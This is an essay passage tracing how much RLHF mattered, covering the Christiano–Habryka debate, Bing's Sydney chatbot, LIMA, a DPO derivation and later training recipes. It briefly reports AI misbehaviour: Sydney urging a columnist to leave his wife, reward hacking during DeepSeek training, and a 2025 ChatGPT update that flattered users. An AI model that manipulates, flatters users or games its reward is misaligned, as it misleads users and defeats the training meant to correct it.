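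The balance changes if researchers and companies got head starts of different lengths. Researchers could study the method from 2017, while it reached a mass product in late 2022. If companies would have developed RLHF by 2022 anyway, researchers gained five years and companies gained nothing. Christiano believed roughly this, and the view is consistent, but it assumes companies could have built the method quickly once it became profitable. OpenAI's history suggests they could not. The team that Irving started in 2018 took about two years to get good results on summaries, and InstructGPT then reused nearly all of that algorithm. A company starting from nothing in 2021 would probably not have finished by 2022.

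The value of the researchers' head start is also uncertain. Christiano wanted a working version of RLHF so that people could study how it fails and build more ambitious methods on it, such as debate. He also wanted developers to adopt a clean method with an adjustable reward before they settled on something cruder. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work had not gone well on GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He thought the most compelling argument against the value of his work was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked at a smaller scale.

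On the other side, he argued that holding RLHF back would have delayed progress less than it seems. Without it, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Once they noticed, investment would have surged and progress would have been faster and more abrupt. He thought this would have cancelled most of the benefit of the delay. He also thought losing a week in 2018 mattered little, because so few people were then doing anything to reduce the risks. He took more seriously the charge that people worried about safety had helped to train large language models in the first place, regardless of what they did with human feedback.

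### Would good examples have been enough for ChatGPT?

ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series, which was considerably stronger than GPT-3, so Habryka was wrong when he at first described RLHF as nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought three other things mattered more than RLHF: OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, anyone could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

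One commenter had used text-davinci-002, OpenAI's imitation-trained model, to write dialogues and run small Turing tests, and found the results unimpressive. The commenter thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. But text-davinci-002 was not a chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from reinforcement learning or from training on dialogue.

Habryka's better argument was that it would have been much harder, with examples alone, to stop a chatbot from making offensive or controversial statements. He thought such statements had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. Someone else suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but still prevent many more bad ones, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to release a product. Ordinary comparisons of text-davinci-002 with its RLHF-trained successor would not have measured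 how well RLHF prevented bad answers, because they did not involve thousands of users trying to make the model misbehave.

### Sydney

Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its search engine Bing in February 2023 looked like a test of this question. Users discovered that the chatbot's code name was Sydney. Fortune (2023) reported that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose was left "deeply unsettled" by a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife.

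Willison, in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, drew attention to a theory from the writer Gwern Branwen. Gwern guessed that OpenAI had given Microsoft an advanced model without the RLHF that went into ChatGPT, and that Microsoft had rushed it out to beat Google. He had several reasons:

- Microsoft had only about two and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, too little to build an RLHF pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning is much simpler.
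- Sydney often repeated itself, as plain language models do. ChatGPT did not, presumably because labellers had marked repetition down.
- A model trained by imitation can go further and further astray once a conversation leaves the range of its examples, because each strange reply becomes part of the text it continues.
- Microsoft's public account of how it had made the chatbot safe described fine-tuning and filters but no reward model.

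Habryka took Sydney as evidence of what happens when a company uses the next best technique. He called the result "economically unviable".

Later reports confirmed part of the theory. In March, Microsoft said that Bing had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI had advised against using the model in Bing without further training. Gwern considered this further proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF, but "further training" could mean several things. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on the chatbot, wrote on 1 March that Bing's new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. Bing therefore used some RLHF by March, but his remark doesn't establish whether it did in February.

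Sydney's behaviour also had causes unrelated to the choice between imitation and RLHF. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* said that very long conversations confused the model and produced an unintended tone. Parakhin explained that the model could lose track of who had said what and start predicting the user's next message. Because the chatbot searched the live web, it could also read reports of its own strange behaviour and continue behaving that way.

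One participant in the debate with Habryka accepted Gwern's theory but concluded that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA had used RLHF, and neither repeated itself as Sydney did. Habryka was sceptical and proposed a bet. He expected Sydney to keep failing much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF.

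Sydney is therefore weak evidence. If Gwern was right, a rushed chatbot without RLHF failed in public, but a careful one might not have.

### A thousand good examples

In May 2023, a group led from Meta tested how well a model could perform when trained on careful examples alone (Zhou, Liu and colleagues 2023, *LIMA*). They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter pretrained model, LLaMA, on only 1,000 prompts and answers, without comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 of the examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and added 250 that people had written for the purpose.

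They then gave LIMA and several commercial models 300 new prompts and asked people which answers were better.

| LIMA compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use. This supports Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. It also fills a gap left by OpenAI's work on summaries, which had compared RLHF only with imitation of ordinary Reddit users.

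The figures count ties in LIMA's favour, though, so people strictly preferred GPT-4's answer 57 percent of the time. The models also differed in their pretraining, whereas a fair test of RLHF would have trained the same LLaMA model with and without it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product and that a hostile prompt could easily produce a weak answer, which is the weakness Habryka had in mind.

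Meta itself went beyond imitation two months later. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot trained on 27,540 written examples and then on more than a million human comparisons. Many of the team had initially preferred supervised examples, but they came to regard reinforcement learning as highly effective for its cost. People can often recognise an answer better than any they could write themselves, and comparisons let a model learn from those judgements.

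LIMA also came after ChatGPT had shown what a good assistant sounds like, which a team choosing 1,000 examples in 2020 would have had to work out for itself. But LIMA does show that a strong pretrained model needed very little further training to become a passable assistant. Without RLHF, the public would probably still have got a chatbot, perhaps a less reliable one, within a year or two of ChatGPT's release.

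### Comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) developed at Stanford, keeps the human comparisons and the KL penalty, so it replaces less of RLHF than LIMA does.

Their derivation starts from the best possible policy for a given reward and KL penalty, which OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 had already written down:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

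Here π_ref is the reference model, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to prompt x add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean going through every possible answer, so nobody can use this formula directly. But taking logarithms and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so the term cancels. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, the usual loss for a reward model becomes a loss for the policy itself:

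loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred answer 148 times as likely as under the reference model, a log-ratio of 5, and the rejected answer 1/148 as likely, a log-ratio of −5. With β at 0.1, the difference is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the loss falls to about 0.31. An RLHF reward model has the same loss when it scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, but here the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward model.

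Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. DPO was also simpler to run and less sensitive to its settings.

So learning from comparisons did not strictly require RLHF's most difficult stage. The mathematics needed to skip it had been available since at least 2019, but it took four years for a university group to find the shortcut. The group still relied on earlier RLHF research, and its test data included comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had released.

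DPO also still needs people to judge the answers, which is the most expensive part. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so nobody corrects the policy when it starts to produce something new. The 2017 agents that learned only from early comparisons had the same weakness.

### What human preferences still do

For tasks such as mathematics and programming, developers now often use a program to check the answer, so they don't need a reward model to score it. The August 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook includes recipes both with and without such checks among the field's canonical ones, from InstructGPT to Tülu 3 and DeepSeek. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3, released in 2024, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

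The Chinese company DeepSeek took this furthest in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on checkable problems alone. It avoided learned reward models because a policy can exploit their errors. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the main model, R1, DeepSeek added example answers and a final stage with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer training with them led to reward hacking, which OpenAI and DeepMind had also seen in Atari games.

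The comparisons for R1's helpfulness model came from another DeepSeek language model instead of people. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) similarly describes a model that judges its own answers against written criteria when no program can check them. This approach is closer to Anthropic's Constitutional AI than to InstructGPT. It keeps the learned judgement of quality but needs far less human labour.

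Human comparisons still appear in published recipes. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one stage of reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems and a later one covering more than 20 kinds of task. The later stage combines fixed rules, a model that compares answers with a reference answer, and, for questions without a reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences.

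OpenAI also still used human reactions in 2025, with mixed results. That April it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

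These reports describe a smaller role for human-preference rewards than in 2022, mostly for tone, helpfulness and open-ended requests. They don't show that RLHF was dispensable earlier. Training on tasks with checkable answers works best with a model that already solves some of them, and it doesn't teach a model how to comfort someone or write a good letter. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm was a simplified form of PPO and kept the KL penalty to a reference model. But PPO had been public since 2017, so a group that wanted to train language models on mathematics would not have needed to wait for RLHF.
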